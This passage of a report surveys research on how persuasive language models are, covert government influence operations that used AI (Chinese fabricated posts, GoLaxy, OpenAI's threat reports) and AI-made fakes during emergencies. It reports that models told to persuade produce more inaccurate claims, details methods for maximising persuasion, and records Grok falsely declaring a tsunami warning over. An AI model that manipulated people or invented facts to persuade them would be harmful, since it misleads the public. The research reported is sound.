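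The characters' psychology also depends on the designers' assumptions. POSIM assigns its simulated users types such as curiosity-seeking, venting, resentment of authority and following the crowd. It lists no type for people with a justified complaint. Simulated users who want to vent may well respond badly to sympathy, but residents whose homes have flooded might respond differently, especially if the message also gave a repair date.

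*IntervenSim* (2026) models the steering of public opinion in more detail. In its model, accounts at the source of a story first direct the public's attention and then shape how people interpret what they see. An agency could use such a tool to find the clearest way to explain a pump failure, or the topic most likely to make people forget about it. If the only goal is to reduce negative sentiment, the distraction could score better than the explanation.

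### How persuasive models are

The largest experiments on persuasion tested real people and mostly concerned politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model's task was to move them towards a position the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

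The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted opinions by 11.8 points relative to the control group, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear will make models persuasive, made little difference. Giving the model information about the participant added 0.43 points on average, and no method of doing so added more than one point. Instructing the model to use facts and evidence worked much better, raising the effect from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to 10.6. This gives emergency agencies a good reason not to collect residents' personal details for persuasion, though an assistant still needs to be told whether somebody uses a wheelchair.

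The researchers also trained a model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial one. Both a county office and someone spreading a rumour could run such a system cheaply.

People hold some opinions more firmly than others. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters only 3.9 points towards her. Somebody who has distrusted the local government for years may be similarly hard to persuade.

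Models have also persuaded people more effectively than experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000, but the models still shifted people's views 4.6 points further.

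The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Relying on long replies could be a problem in emergencies, when people deciding whether to leave need a few clear instructions more than 300 persuasive words.

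The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. This matters a great deal if officials want people to keep an emergency kit all year, though it hardly matters if they need people to leave a valley tonight.

### The cost in accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive in the 2025 experiments often made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81 per cent accurate overall. The table shows how that share fell when the model was told to use facts and evidence, the most persuasive approach.

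| Model | With instructions to use facts | With other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

A model asked for more facts seems to run out of accurate ones and start giving inaccurate ones. The researchers estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation. About 30 per cent of those claims, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one per conversation in the average condition.

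The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. An agency could probably limit a chatbot to vetted facts without making it much less persuasive, as long as there are enough of them. In the first hours of an emergency there may not be, and a model told to persuade people could invent a flood depth or number of deaths.

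People are unlikely to notice when a persuader's claims are inaccurate. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people felt that it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less, so an agency would have to check its own system's claims rather than rely on complaints from residents or on the system's success in changing their minds.

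### Vaccines, conspiracy theories and rumours

Health trials come closer to what emergency agencies want, because they concern actions that protect people. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,671 parents of schoolgirls in Shanghai and Anhui province. HPV is a virus that causes cervical cancer, and most of these families would have to pay for the vaccine. The researchers randomly assigned some school classes to a chatbot and others to the usual local promotion.

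Within two weeks, 7.1 per cent of parents in the chatbot group had got their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8 per cent in the other group. Most of these parents had only booked. In the chatbot group, 17 girls had received the vaccine, compared with one in the other group. The chatbot also slightly improved parents' ability to recognise false rumours about the vaccine. The trial didn't compare the chatbot with a good leaflet or a reminder, so it's unclear how much of the gain required a chatbot.

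A single AI-written message may persuade people as well as a conversation with a chatbot. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a trial with 915 American adults who had never been screened. The chatbot and the single message each raised people's intention to take a stool test by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 7.5 for material written by experts. The trial didn't measure how many people took the test. Its result differs from those of the political experiments, in which conversation worked better, and the reason is unclear. For warnings, a single message is far easier for officials to check and send than a conversation.

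Researchers have also tested whether models can reduce false beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with Americans who suspected a conspiracy after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The researchers recruited 472 people for the first experiment and 1,042 for the second, all within 11 days of the event. Some participants talked to a model that tried to change their minds, some read a list of checked facts, and the rest argued with a model about cats and dogs.

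After about seven minutes, the conversations about the attack had reduced people's belief in their own conspiracy theories by about 7 points out of 100 compared with the chats about pets, and by about 6 points compared with the list of facts. Little was known about the gunman who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on evidence in that experiment. It more often advised caution while the facts were unclear and asked people what would change their minds.

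An official could do the same when a rumour spreads that a dam has burst. Advice to wait for evidence is honest when nobody knows whether the rumour is true, but it could be deadly if the dam has burst. Some suspicions of a cover-up are also true, and a model instructed to talk people out of believing that officials are hiding a pump failure will argue against that belief even if officials are hiding one.

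In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the model generated the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered. Excluding these conversations barely changed the immediate results, but similar errors in an emergency would be dangerous because they could falsely reassure people. A chatbot used to correct rumours needs current facts at least as much as one used to issue warnings.

A model may not need instructions to persuade in order to change people's minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, varied the model's instructions in two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed conspiracy theories, mostly older ones. The conversations still reduced belief when the model was told to inform people rather than persuade them, when it gave shorter answers, and when the researchers told participants beforehand that it would try to change their minds. Only removing the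 facts and arguments weakened the effect substantially. An honest agency can therefore correct a rumour by explaining the evidence, and has little to gain from pressuring people.

Corrections may still fail to convince the people who need them most. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had Americans use ChatGPT to check claims about the climate. How credible they found its answers depended mainly on the reader. People who already accepted the scientific consensus, knew ChatGPT or were younger found it more credible. A resident who distrusts both scientists and chatbots may need to hear the correction from a neighbour or a local firefighter.

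### Does changing minds change what people do?

Models can change what people do as well as what they say they believe, though a shift in stated belief is a poor guide to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, from two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. After talking to a model, people were more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

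But the versions of the model that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies. The one based on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The mixture included appeals to emotion and to future regret, which can become manipulative.

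The vaccine trial supports the same conclusion. Parents in the chatbot group booked more appointments, but their stated willingness to vaccinate changed no more than the other group's, and it fell slightly in both. About three-quarters of the parents had been willing from the start, so many probably needed practical help more than persuasion. Those in the chatbot group asked it about cost, side effects and where to go, and 49 per cent of them consulted a health professional, compared with 18 per cent of the other group.

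Similarly, in the petition experiments, behaviour changed mostly among people who already supported the cause. In a flood, a chatbot may therefore be most useful to residents who intend to leave but haven't made plans. It could ask which road they will take, who will collect their relatives and where their pets will stay. Arguing with people who don't believe the warning may achieve less.

Applying this to evacuation is still a guess, because signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing. Leaving home can cost a night's wages or a hotel bill, and some people have no car. Even the largest effect on petitions might become very small for an action that hard. A chatbot that can book a lift would probably get more people to leave than one with better arguments.

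A chatbot's effect also depends on how many people talk to it. In an invented example, 3,000 households have stayed behind after a warning. If 5 per cent of them talk to a chatbot and it persuades an extra 20 per cent of those to go, 30 more households leave. If a clearer phone alert reaches 90 per cent of the 3,000 and persuades only an extra 2 per cent of those, 54 more leave. Most of these experiments can't show how many people would talk to a chatbot in an emergency, because their participants had signed up for a paid survey.

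## How do governments steer opinion covertly?

Governments can also use covert messaging, which hides or disguises its source, to reach people who never agreed to talk to them. They did this on a large scale before generative models existed. These models have made posts cheaper to write and easier to vary, but most of the operations that companies have exposed since 2025 reached few readers. A campaign with few readers may still work, because a government can bury a complaint or frighten a critic without persuading anyone.

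### Fabricated posts in China

Chinese internet users call suspected government commenters the "50-cent party", after a rumour that officials pay them half a yuan per post. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) found that these commenters almost never argue with the government's critics, although journalists and scholars had long assumed that they did.

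The researchers' evidence came from two years of emails that an anonymous blogger leaked in December 2014. The emails were from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. Staff had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit, which gave the researchers 43,757 posts known to come from official sources. More than 200 government agencies had contributed 99.3 per cent of them. Nearly all the writers were government employees, and the researchers found no evidence that they were paid by the post or that bots had written any of the posts.

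A random sample of 200 of these posts contained no arguments with critics or taunts of foreign countries. About 80 per cent of the full set was "cheerleading", such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and 14 per cent was uncontroversial praise or suggestions. King and colleagues also looked at posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50-cent party. Of those posts, 65 per cent contained arguments or taunts, so the public seems to have suspected the wrong people.

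The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the district office sent an email at 5.30 pm describing a terrorist incident. By 8 pm it was reporting hundreds of new posts on topics such as local economic development. Another 3,500 posts followed a railway explosion in Urumqi. The largest burst, of more than 18,000, came at the Qingming festival, when people honour the dead and officials worry about protests. The office instructed commenters to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events". King and colleagues take "emergency events" to mean those that could bring crowds onto the streets, and conclude that the posts were meant to change the subject.

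To study counties beyond Zhanggong, the researchers had to identify such accounts without a leak. They selected Weibo accounts that had reacted to a county government's posts and had ten or fewer followers. In a random sample of 100 counties, 64 per cent of these accounts' posts were cheerleading and only about 8 per cent argued or taunted. The researchers then posed as ordinary citizens and asked account holders, in flattering terms, whether they had experience of public opinion guidance. Among those who replied, 59 per cent said yes, compared with 57 per cent of the known Zhanggong commenters and 19 per cent of ordinary users. Only 6.5 per cent replied, but the similar results for the selected accounts and the known commenters suggest that the method mostly found the right accounts.

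The study is best known for its estimate that the government fabricates 448 million posts a year. King and colleagues reached it in four steps:

1. The leaked emails contained 30,215 posts from a single year. They covered 202 of the 1,031 accounts that the researchers had identified in Zhanggong, so the district's total was probably about 154,000.
2. Dividing by the district's internet users gave 0.531 posts per user.
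3. Applying that rate to Jiangxi province gave 10.65 million posts.
4. Dividing by Jiangxi's internet users gave 0.7255 posts per user, and multiplying by China's 618 million users gave 448 million.

The rate rises between steps 2 and 4 because the calculation uses two different counts of Jiangxi's internet users, about 20 million and then 14.68 million. Applying Zhanggong's rate directly to the whole country gives about 328 million. Both figures assume that Zhanggong is a typical district, so "hundreds of millions" is a safer summary than 448 million.

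Even the higher figure is a small share of all posts. About half of the fabricated posts went to government websites. The other 212 million went to commercial sites, where they made up about one in 380 of some 80 billion posts. That low share helps explain why officials concentrated them in bursts. King and colleagues say they couldn't measure how much the posts distracted people.

The state newspaper Global Times responded to an early draft of King and colleagues' paper with an editorial defending public opinion guidance, and claimed that Chinese society generally accepted the need for it. King and colleagues examined comments on the editorial and found that, among those that took a position, 82 per cent on the newspaper's own site were supportive, but only 30 per cent on Weibo were.

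### The Philippines campaign

At the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, the US military also ran fake accounts that posed as Filipinos and attacked Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine (Reuters, *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*, 2024). Sinovac was the first vaccine available in the Philippines. Reuters identified at least 300 of the accounts on X.

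The motive was rivalry with China. "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective," a senior officer told Reuters, as quoted in Democracy Now!'s interview with the reporter. According to the Scientific American opinion piece *The Pentagon’s Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility*, the defence secretary approved the campaign and the Biden administration ended it soon after taking office.

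The Zhanggong posts mostly changed the subject, whereas these posts discouraged people from protecting themselves against a deadly disease. Reporters established that the campaign existed and who approved it, but not how many Filipinos refused or delayed a vaccine because of it. People had many other reasons to hesitate.

### What generative models change

The most obvious change is that generative AI makes posts cheaper to write, though a large state saves less than one might expect. At two minutes each, writing 448 million posts a year would take about 15 million hours, or roughly 7,500 full-time jobs, which is fewer than three per Chinese county. The saving matters more to a contractor, a poorer government or a small unit that wants to target another country.

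Varied wording helps fabricated posts get past software that looks for copied text, but not past every kind of detection. King and colleagues identified the accounts in their study by follower numbers and behaviour, without using the text.

Clumsy English or Japanese used to give away operators who targeted foreign audiences. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who used Chinese prompts to generate comments in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan.

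Finally, models can reply in real time. This could matter a great deal, because conversations changed opinions more than single messages did in the large political experiments. Criminals already use chatbots this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably based in Cambodia, in which a flirtatious chatbot greeted targets before human staff took over. The political operations that OpenAI has described, however, relied mostly on posts, comments and articles.

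Models do not supply an audience, however. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network, generated seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. The wording differed a little between posts, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

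### The laboratories' threat reports

Most public evidence about covert use of models comes from OpenAI, which bans accounts and then describes what their owners were doing. In the three months before June 2025, it disrupted ten malicious operations, four of them probably run by the Chinese government, according to KPBS (2025). Some of the Chinese propagandists also used ChatGPT to write performance reviews of their work for their bosses.

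OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A rating of 1 means an operation stayed on one platform and didn't spread, 3 means it reached several communities on several platforms, and 4 means it got into mainstream media. The table shows five ratings from 2026. The October ratings appear in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

| Operation | Reported | Evidence of reach | Rating |
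|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts criticising US data centres and tariffs | June | Little or no engagement on X | 1 |
| Comments from the Rybar network | February | Wide spread on X and Telegram, no mainstream coverage found | 3 |
| Russian articles on African politics | February | Published by African news sites under the name of an academic who apparently doesn't exist | 4 |
| Iranian articles on the US-Iran war | October | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, often with few reactions | 4 |
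| Russian front organisation in Latin America | October | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The scale measures how far a message travels. An article that a newspaper prints and nobody believes can still score 4.

OpenAI did not rate its most revealing case, which involved a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had been polishing reports on what they called "cyber special operations", and in October 2025 they asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but at the end of the month the user came back with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

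OpenAI confirmed parts of what the user described. Its investigators found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms, along with cartoons accusing Takaichi of far-right links. They also found an X account from 2023 that had falsely announced the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, which matched another operation in the reports. Other details come only from the user, including 300 operators in one province, more than 100 tactics and trials of the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The user also described a plan to get a platform to remove content by sending it forged American court documents, but said it was never carried out.

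Hardly anyone saw the posts against Takaichi. The YouTube videos had at most four views each, and the most popular cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108. In a separate update, the user recorded that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3 per cent) had received over 300 shares or comments.

The two Chinese networks in the June 2026 report did no better, but they help explain who does this work. OpenAI thinks one belonged to a private company with provincial governments as clients. Members of the other wrote like people in the public security system, and asked for assessments of the "public opinion risk" from protests, school-bullying incidents and petitioners. The same people may therefore both monitor opinion and fabricate it. Members of this second network also asked for a design for a system to automatically collect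 "harmful" posts by "key persons". OpenAI describes this as a request for a concept, so it is evidence of intent but not of a working system.

Russian operations have put more effort into looking respectable. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a supposedly Israeli institute that had published other people's academic work and a "sovereignty" index favourable to Russia. The institute seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

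The Latin American operation was much more successful. Its operators controlled a research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees produced much of the centre's published material themselves. The front therefore owed a lot of its credibility to their own research.

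During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the same operators released a fake recording of a state water company employee claiming that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim, which Johnson treats as a sign that the story had reached a wider audience.

A denial, though, shows only that officials had heard the rumour and thought it worth answering, not that residents believed it or acted on it. Good emergency agencies deny dangerous rumours early, before many people have heard them. An operation can therefore get a higher rating partly because officials responded quickly.

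OpenAI's evidence is also limited because the company sees only what people do with its own models, and many operators use several. The author of the African articles also used Google's Gemini, and the Chinese police user described models running on local machines, which no outside company can monitor. OpenAI also has its own interests. It was one of the targets of the campaign in the June report, and it presented the findings as part of a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI. A company making that argument would gain more from a frightening result, which makes OpenAI's low ratings fairly believable.

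### The GoLaxy documents

An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, set up the Chinese company GoLaxy in 2010, according to Defense One (2025). Publicly, GoLaxy offers to gather data and analyse public sentiment. In internal documents, however, it claims that its "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, can reshape opinion on the Chinese government's behalf, according to a New York Times text reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The 399 pages of documents became public in August 2025 through two Vanderbilt University researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

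Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) describes campaigns that the company "apparently deployed" in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The AI Incident Database (2025) lists three activities from the press coverage:

- GoLaxy reportedly monitored 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter accounts in 2020, as part of an effort to counter critics of the new National Security Law.
- In 2022 and 2023, it allegedly used fake Facebook accounts to amplify praise for China's zero-Covid policy.
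- Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, it reportedly recommended messages that would weaken the governing party.

Only the zero-Covid campaign clearly involved posts that the public could see. The others involved tracking accounts, which is monitoring, or making recommendations, which the client could have ignored. The zero-Covid campaign is also the closest to emergency communication, because the policy confined people to their homes and officials needed them to put up with it.

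Taipei Times (2025), citing a Japanese newspaper, reported that the documents also covered propaganda aimed at Taiwan's 2026 local elections and 2028 presidential election. Firstpost reported that GoLaxy had also collected data on American lawmakers, but that no direct campaign against Americans had come to light.

There are good reasons to discount the company's claims. Defense One notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control, although the documents indicate work with senior intelligence, Party and military bodies. Schneier (2025), in *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*, points out that propaganda tools are also commercial products, which companies have to market and sell in competitive bids. A sales document is therefore much better evidence of what customers want than of what the tools can do.

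Targeting individuals, GoLaxy's main selling point, may be less persuasive than it looks. The Record describes the company's fake characters as handcrafted for a single target, whereas older campaigns aimed at broad groups such as retirees in Florida. But in the British experiments, giving models personal information about participants added less than half a point to their persuasiveness. Precise targeting could still help identify whom to threaten or whose friends to approach. Goldstein and Benson discussed with Lawfare how difficult it is to measure effectiveness, and the documents do not resolve that difficulty.

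### Automated censorship

AI has changed censorship more clearly than any other part of covert guidance. The rapid automated deletion that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute documented is already in daily use, while many of GoLaxy's plans are not.

Speed matters in censorship because posts spread. Suppose a video of a burning factory gets 100 viewers a minute. If a human censor takes an hour to find it, 6,000 people have seen it, and some of them have saved copies. If software finds it in ten seconds, only about 17 people have seen it, and they may not realise that anybody removed it. The other 5,983 never see it.

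However, deleting posts may anger people who notice it. King and colleagues cite evidence of this and suggest that fabricated posts let officials control discussion with less deletion. They also argue that both methods are aimed at preventing crowds on the streets, since their earlier studies found that censors left much criticism alone and concentrated on posts that could lead to such gatherings.

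Chinese officials can't order foreign platforms to delete posts, so they try to trick them into it. The police user in OpenAI's February report claimed that operators had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into angry replies and then filed thousands of complaints about him. The user said they had also created dozens of accounts resembling his. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, though OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints were the cause. A search for his name returned impostors.

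### Do covert campaigns work?

Most of the fake accounts that OpenAI exposed had almost no readers, so they could have persuaded few people. The exceptions depended on large existing followings, established news outlets or unsuspecting local staff. Sceptics are probably right to doubt the influence of foreign campaigns that rely on new accounts and machine-written comments.

Drowning out a complaint can work even if nobody likes, shares or believes the fabricated posts. If 100 of 1,000 posts about a factory explosion ask why the alarms failed, somebody who reads 20 posts at random has about an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one of those questions. If officials add 3,000 cheerful posts about rescue crews, the chance falls to about 40 per cent.

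This only works if the cheerful posts appear in the same place as the questions. Many platforms rank posts by popularity, so a fabricated post with no likes would rank low. Posting in volume should work better under a hashtag, in search results sorted by date, or in the comments on government websites, where Zhanggong's staff put about half of their posts. It should also work better at home than abroad, because domestic censors can also remove the questions. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it in a real emergency.

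Harassment needs even fewer readers, because a threat can be effective when only its target sees it. Judged by views, it would look like a failure. In the Chinese police reports, staff claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI takes these claims seriously because the user also described physical and psychological harassment. But the staff were describing their own success, and three of the accounts they had targeted were still active at the end of November 2025.

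The same incentive explains why campaigns can continue for years without achieving much. Zhanggong's commenters emailed their posts to the propaganda office to claim credit, and ten years later Chinese operators were using ChatGPT to write up their work for their bosses. Staff who are judged by the number of posts will produce many of them whether or not they change opinion, so the size of an operation is poor evidence that it works. However, operations that nobody has exposed may be working better than the known ones.

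In an emergency, a covert campaign can do serious harm even if it sways very few people. If a campaign like the one in the Philippines persuaded just one in every thousand of 50 million adults to go without a vaccine, that would be 50,000 people. Researchers would struggle to detect an effect that small, because a survey of 2,000 adults would include only about two of them.

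## How do AI-made fakes affect official messages, and what can officials do?

Official messages now compete with fakes that anyone can make in minutes, such as a video of a wave flooding a town or a notice with the governor's forged signature. The best-documented harm so far is that police and rescuers waste time on emergencies that never happened. Fakes may also make people doubt true warnings, but there is little evidence of how often this happens. Officials can help most by giving people a quick way to check whether a message is real. Punishing people for rumours is much riskier, because some early rumours turn out to be true.

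### The tsunami warning of 29 July 2025

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula at 1.25 pm Hawaii time on 29 July 2025 (30 July in Kamchatka). The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025), which warns Hawaii, first put the magnitude at 8.0 and issued a watch, meaning it was still investigating the threat. It issued a full warning 70 minutes later, after a deep-sea sensor confirmed a major tsunami. The table combines the center's bulletins with a timeline from *PTWC Response as a US TWC*, by its director, McCreery, and adds the time of a false cancellation.

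| Hawaii time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.33 pm | Tsunami watch |
| 2.43 pm | Tsunami warning, with the first wave expected at 7.17 pm |
| 3.23 pm | Time at which, according to the chatbot Grok, the warning ended |
| 3.51 pm | Bulletin confirming that the warning "continues in effect" |
| About 7.10 pm | First waves reach Hawaii |
| 10.38 pm | Center downgrades the warning to an advisory |
| 8.58 am, 30 July | Center cancels the advisory |

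The highest wave on Hawaii's gauges rose 1.74 metres above normal sea level, and the state escaped major damage.

*US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (The Star, 2025) reports that Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social media site X, repeatedly told people that the tsunami warning was over. One answer gave the exact time of 3.23 pm and added that "Hawaii is safe". At that time the warning was 40 minutes old and the first waves were almost four hours away. Four minutes after this answer, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way, so it probably had access to the right information but used it unreliably. Users reported similar errors in Google's AI summaries.

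Meanwhile, AI-made videos of enormous waves were spreading. One that appeared to show them approaching Japan, where the highest wave was 1.3 metres, got more than 39 million views, according to Digital Watch's *AI-generated video misleads as tsunami footage in Japan*. Some of the fakes were older than the earthquake. Full Fact's *Footage showing tsunami engulfing Russian towns is AI-generated* (2025) found that at least four of the ten clips in one compilation were AI-made and had circulated before the tsunami. AAP FactCheck's *PNG social media account sharing fake tsunami footage made with AI* pointed out that another compilation, with over 11 million views, was dated 23 July.

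Much of the false material involved no AI. *Tsunami images test truth after Russian earthquake* (Elmas, 2025) reports that a real 2017 video of high waves in Durban, South Africa, got over 15 million views as supposed tsunami footage. Baig, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Fact check*, describe a rumour that Oprah Winfrey had closed her private road to people fleeing the coast of Maui. Posts about it reached millions of people.

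These falsehoods could have had opposite effects. A video of a giant wave exaggerates the danger and, if anything, encourages people to leave the coast. Grok's answer could have sent people back to the coast, and the rumour about the road could have kept them off a usable escape route. There are no documented cases of anyone doing either. Many people did follow the warning. On the island of Kauai, more than 1,800 went to refuge areas, according to Kauai Now's *Tsunami advisory canceled for state of Hawaiʻi* (2025), though the figure doesn't show how many ignored the warning or why.

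### Forged notices and invented disasters

SuperTalk Mississippi's *Mississippi DPS warns of AI-generated fake public safety advisory* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the Mississippi Department of Public Safety warned of an advisory forged in the name of the governor, Tate Reeves. The document announced statewide restrictions on trail rides, bonfires and other large outdoor events from 1 January 2027. It was made with AI and included state seals, an invented signature and a QR code, according to Bureau of AI's *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media*. The department said the advisory had no legal authority. It told people not to share the document or scan the code, and to check announcements through official channels.

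People forged official messages before generative AI. In September 2020, a letter with a fake version of Mississippi Governor Tate Reeves's signature announced the end of the state's mask requirement, and some Facebook users celebrated (O'Rourke, 2020, *Fake mask letter from Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spreads on social media*). The governor's spokeswoman called the letter "absolutely fake" and referred people to the government's official websites, Jackson Free Press reported. Two days after O'Rourke's article, Reeves let the requirement expire. Because a forged document can contain a claim that is about to come true, a correction should specify what is false.

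In China, people have used AI to invent disasters. On 20 July 2025, posts claimed that a cruise ship had capsized at Yichang, on the Yangtze river, leaving many passengers in the water. Red Hot Cyber's *China cracks down on fake news generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the story was AI-generated and came with manipulated images. It was easy to believe because a cruise ship had capsized on the same river in the same province in 2015, killing 442 people. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps an incident register that includes a report by China's state broadcaster on invented accidents, including a capsized tour boat. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Causes Public Panic and Police Action in China* (2025) classes the harm as real because the stories alarmed the public and police had to intervene.

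Some people fake disasters to make money. In May 2023 a Chinese media company used AI to make a fake video of a huge fire at an industrial zone in Shaoxing, hoping to profit from the online traffic. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* (2025) reports that two people received 13-month prison sentences.

### Three different harms

The best-supported effect of AI-made fakes is that people act on them. In April 2026, a man in Qinghai province used AI to make a photo of himself in the Yellow River so that his wife would think he was attempting suicide. The OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai* (2026) reports that police launched a full-scale search. Three months later, Chinese authorities detained four people and penalised 23 others over AI-made flood content. The OECD's *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation*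 (2026) reports that the content disrupted emergency work in several provinces. The claim of disruption deserves more caution than the Qinghai case because it probably comes from the authorities who made the arrests.

It is much less clear whether fakes make people doubt true warnings. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*, argues that people who know about fakes may hesitate over a genuine warning, and that such hesitation leads to deaths. This is plausible, because people already tend to look for confirmation before they act, and fakes give them more to sort through. But Beaty cites no measurement of the effect. People also ignore warnings because of work, pets or an earlier evacuation for a wave that turned out to be small. Researchers could separate these causes by showing fakes to a random half of a group and then giving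 everyone the same practice warning.

Officials may also dismiss true evidence as fake. If residents post a video of a broken levee, an official who finds it embarrassing can call it AI-made. Legal scholars call this the "liar's dividend", because liars benefit when people know that convincing fakes exist. Officials can also dismiss true evidence honestly. Control room staff who have received twenty fake flood videos may ignore a real one. The tsunami, Mississippi and Yichang cases offer no clear example of this harm, so it is the least documented of the three in AI-related cases, though officials were dismissing true reports as rumours long before generative AI.

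### Secure channels and signed files

The simplest protection is a channel that outsiders can't normally use. Only authorised agencies can send a Wireless Emergency Alert, so copying the state seal doesn't help a forger reach every phone in a county. Agencies can also list all their current notices on one official page, so people can check whether a notice is real. This only works if the list is complete, because otherwise a real notice could be missing from it.

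A secure channel can still carry a false message. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a live alert about a nonexistent missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. Hackers can also take over a trusted channel. Beaty notes that in 2023 they broadcast a fake declaration of martial law by Vladimir Putin in Russian border regions.

Beaty wants authorities to announce the all-clear as deliberately as the warning. This would have helped against Grok's false cancellation, because people who expect the all-clear on their phones can disregard one from a chatbot. Agencies would also have to agree on what "all clear" means. Kauai County gave an all-clear for its coastal evacuation zones at 11.15 pm, while the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center kept its advisory in effect until the next morning. The two didn't conflict, since an advisory mainly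 concerns people in or very near the water, but a resident or a chatbot could easily confuse them.

For documents and pictures that people pass around, agencies can use digital signatures. These work as follows:

1. The agency's software computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that only the agency holds.
3. The recipient's software computes the hash again and checks the signature with the agency's public key.
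4. A certificate from a trusted organisation confirms that the public key belongs to the agency.

If somebody changes "north of the river" to "south of the river" in a signed message, the signature check fails. C2PA, a technical standard for provenance records, uses signatures for pictures and video. Its records can show when a camera took an image, how somebody edited it and whether AI generated it, but not whether a warning is accurate or a scene was staged.

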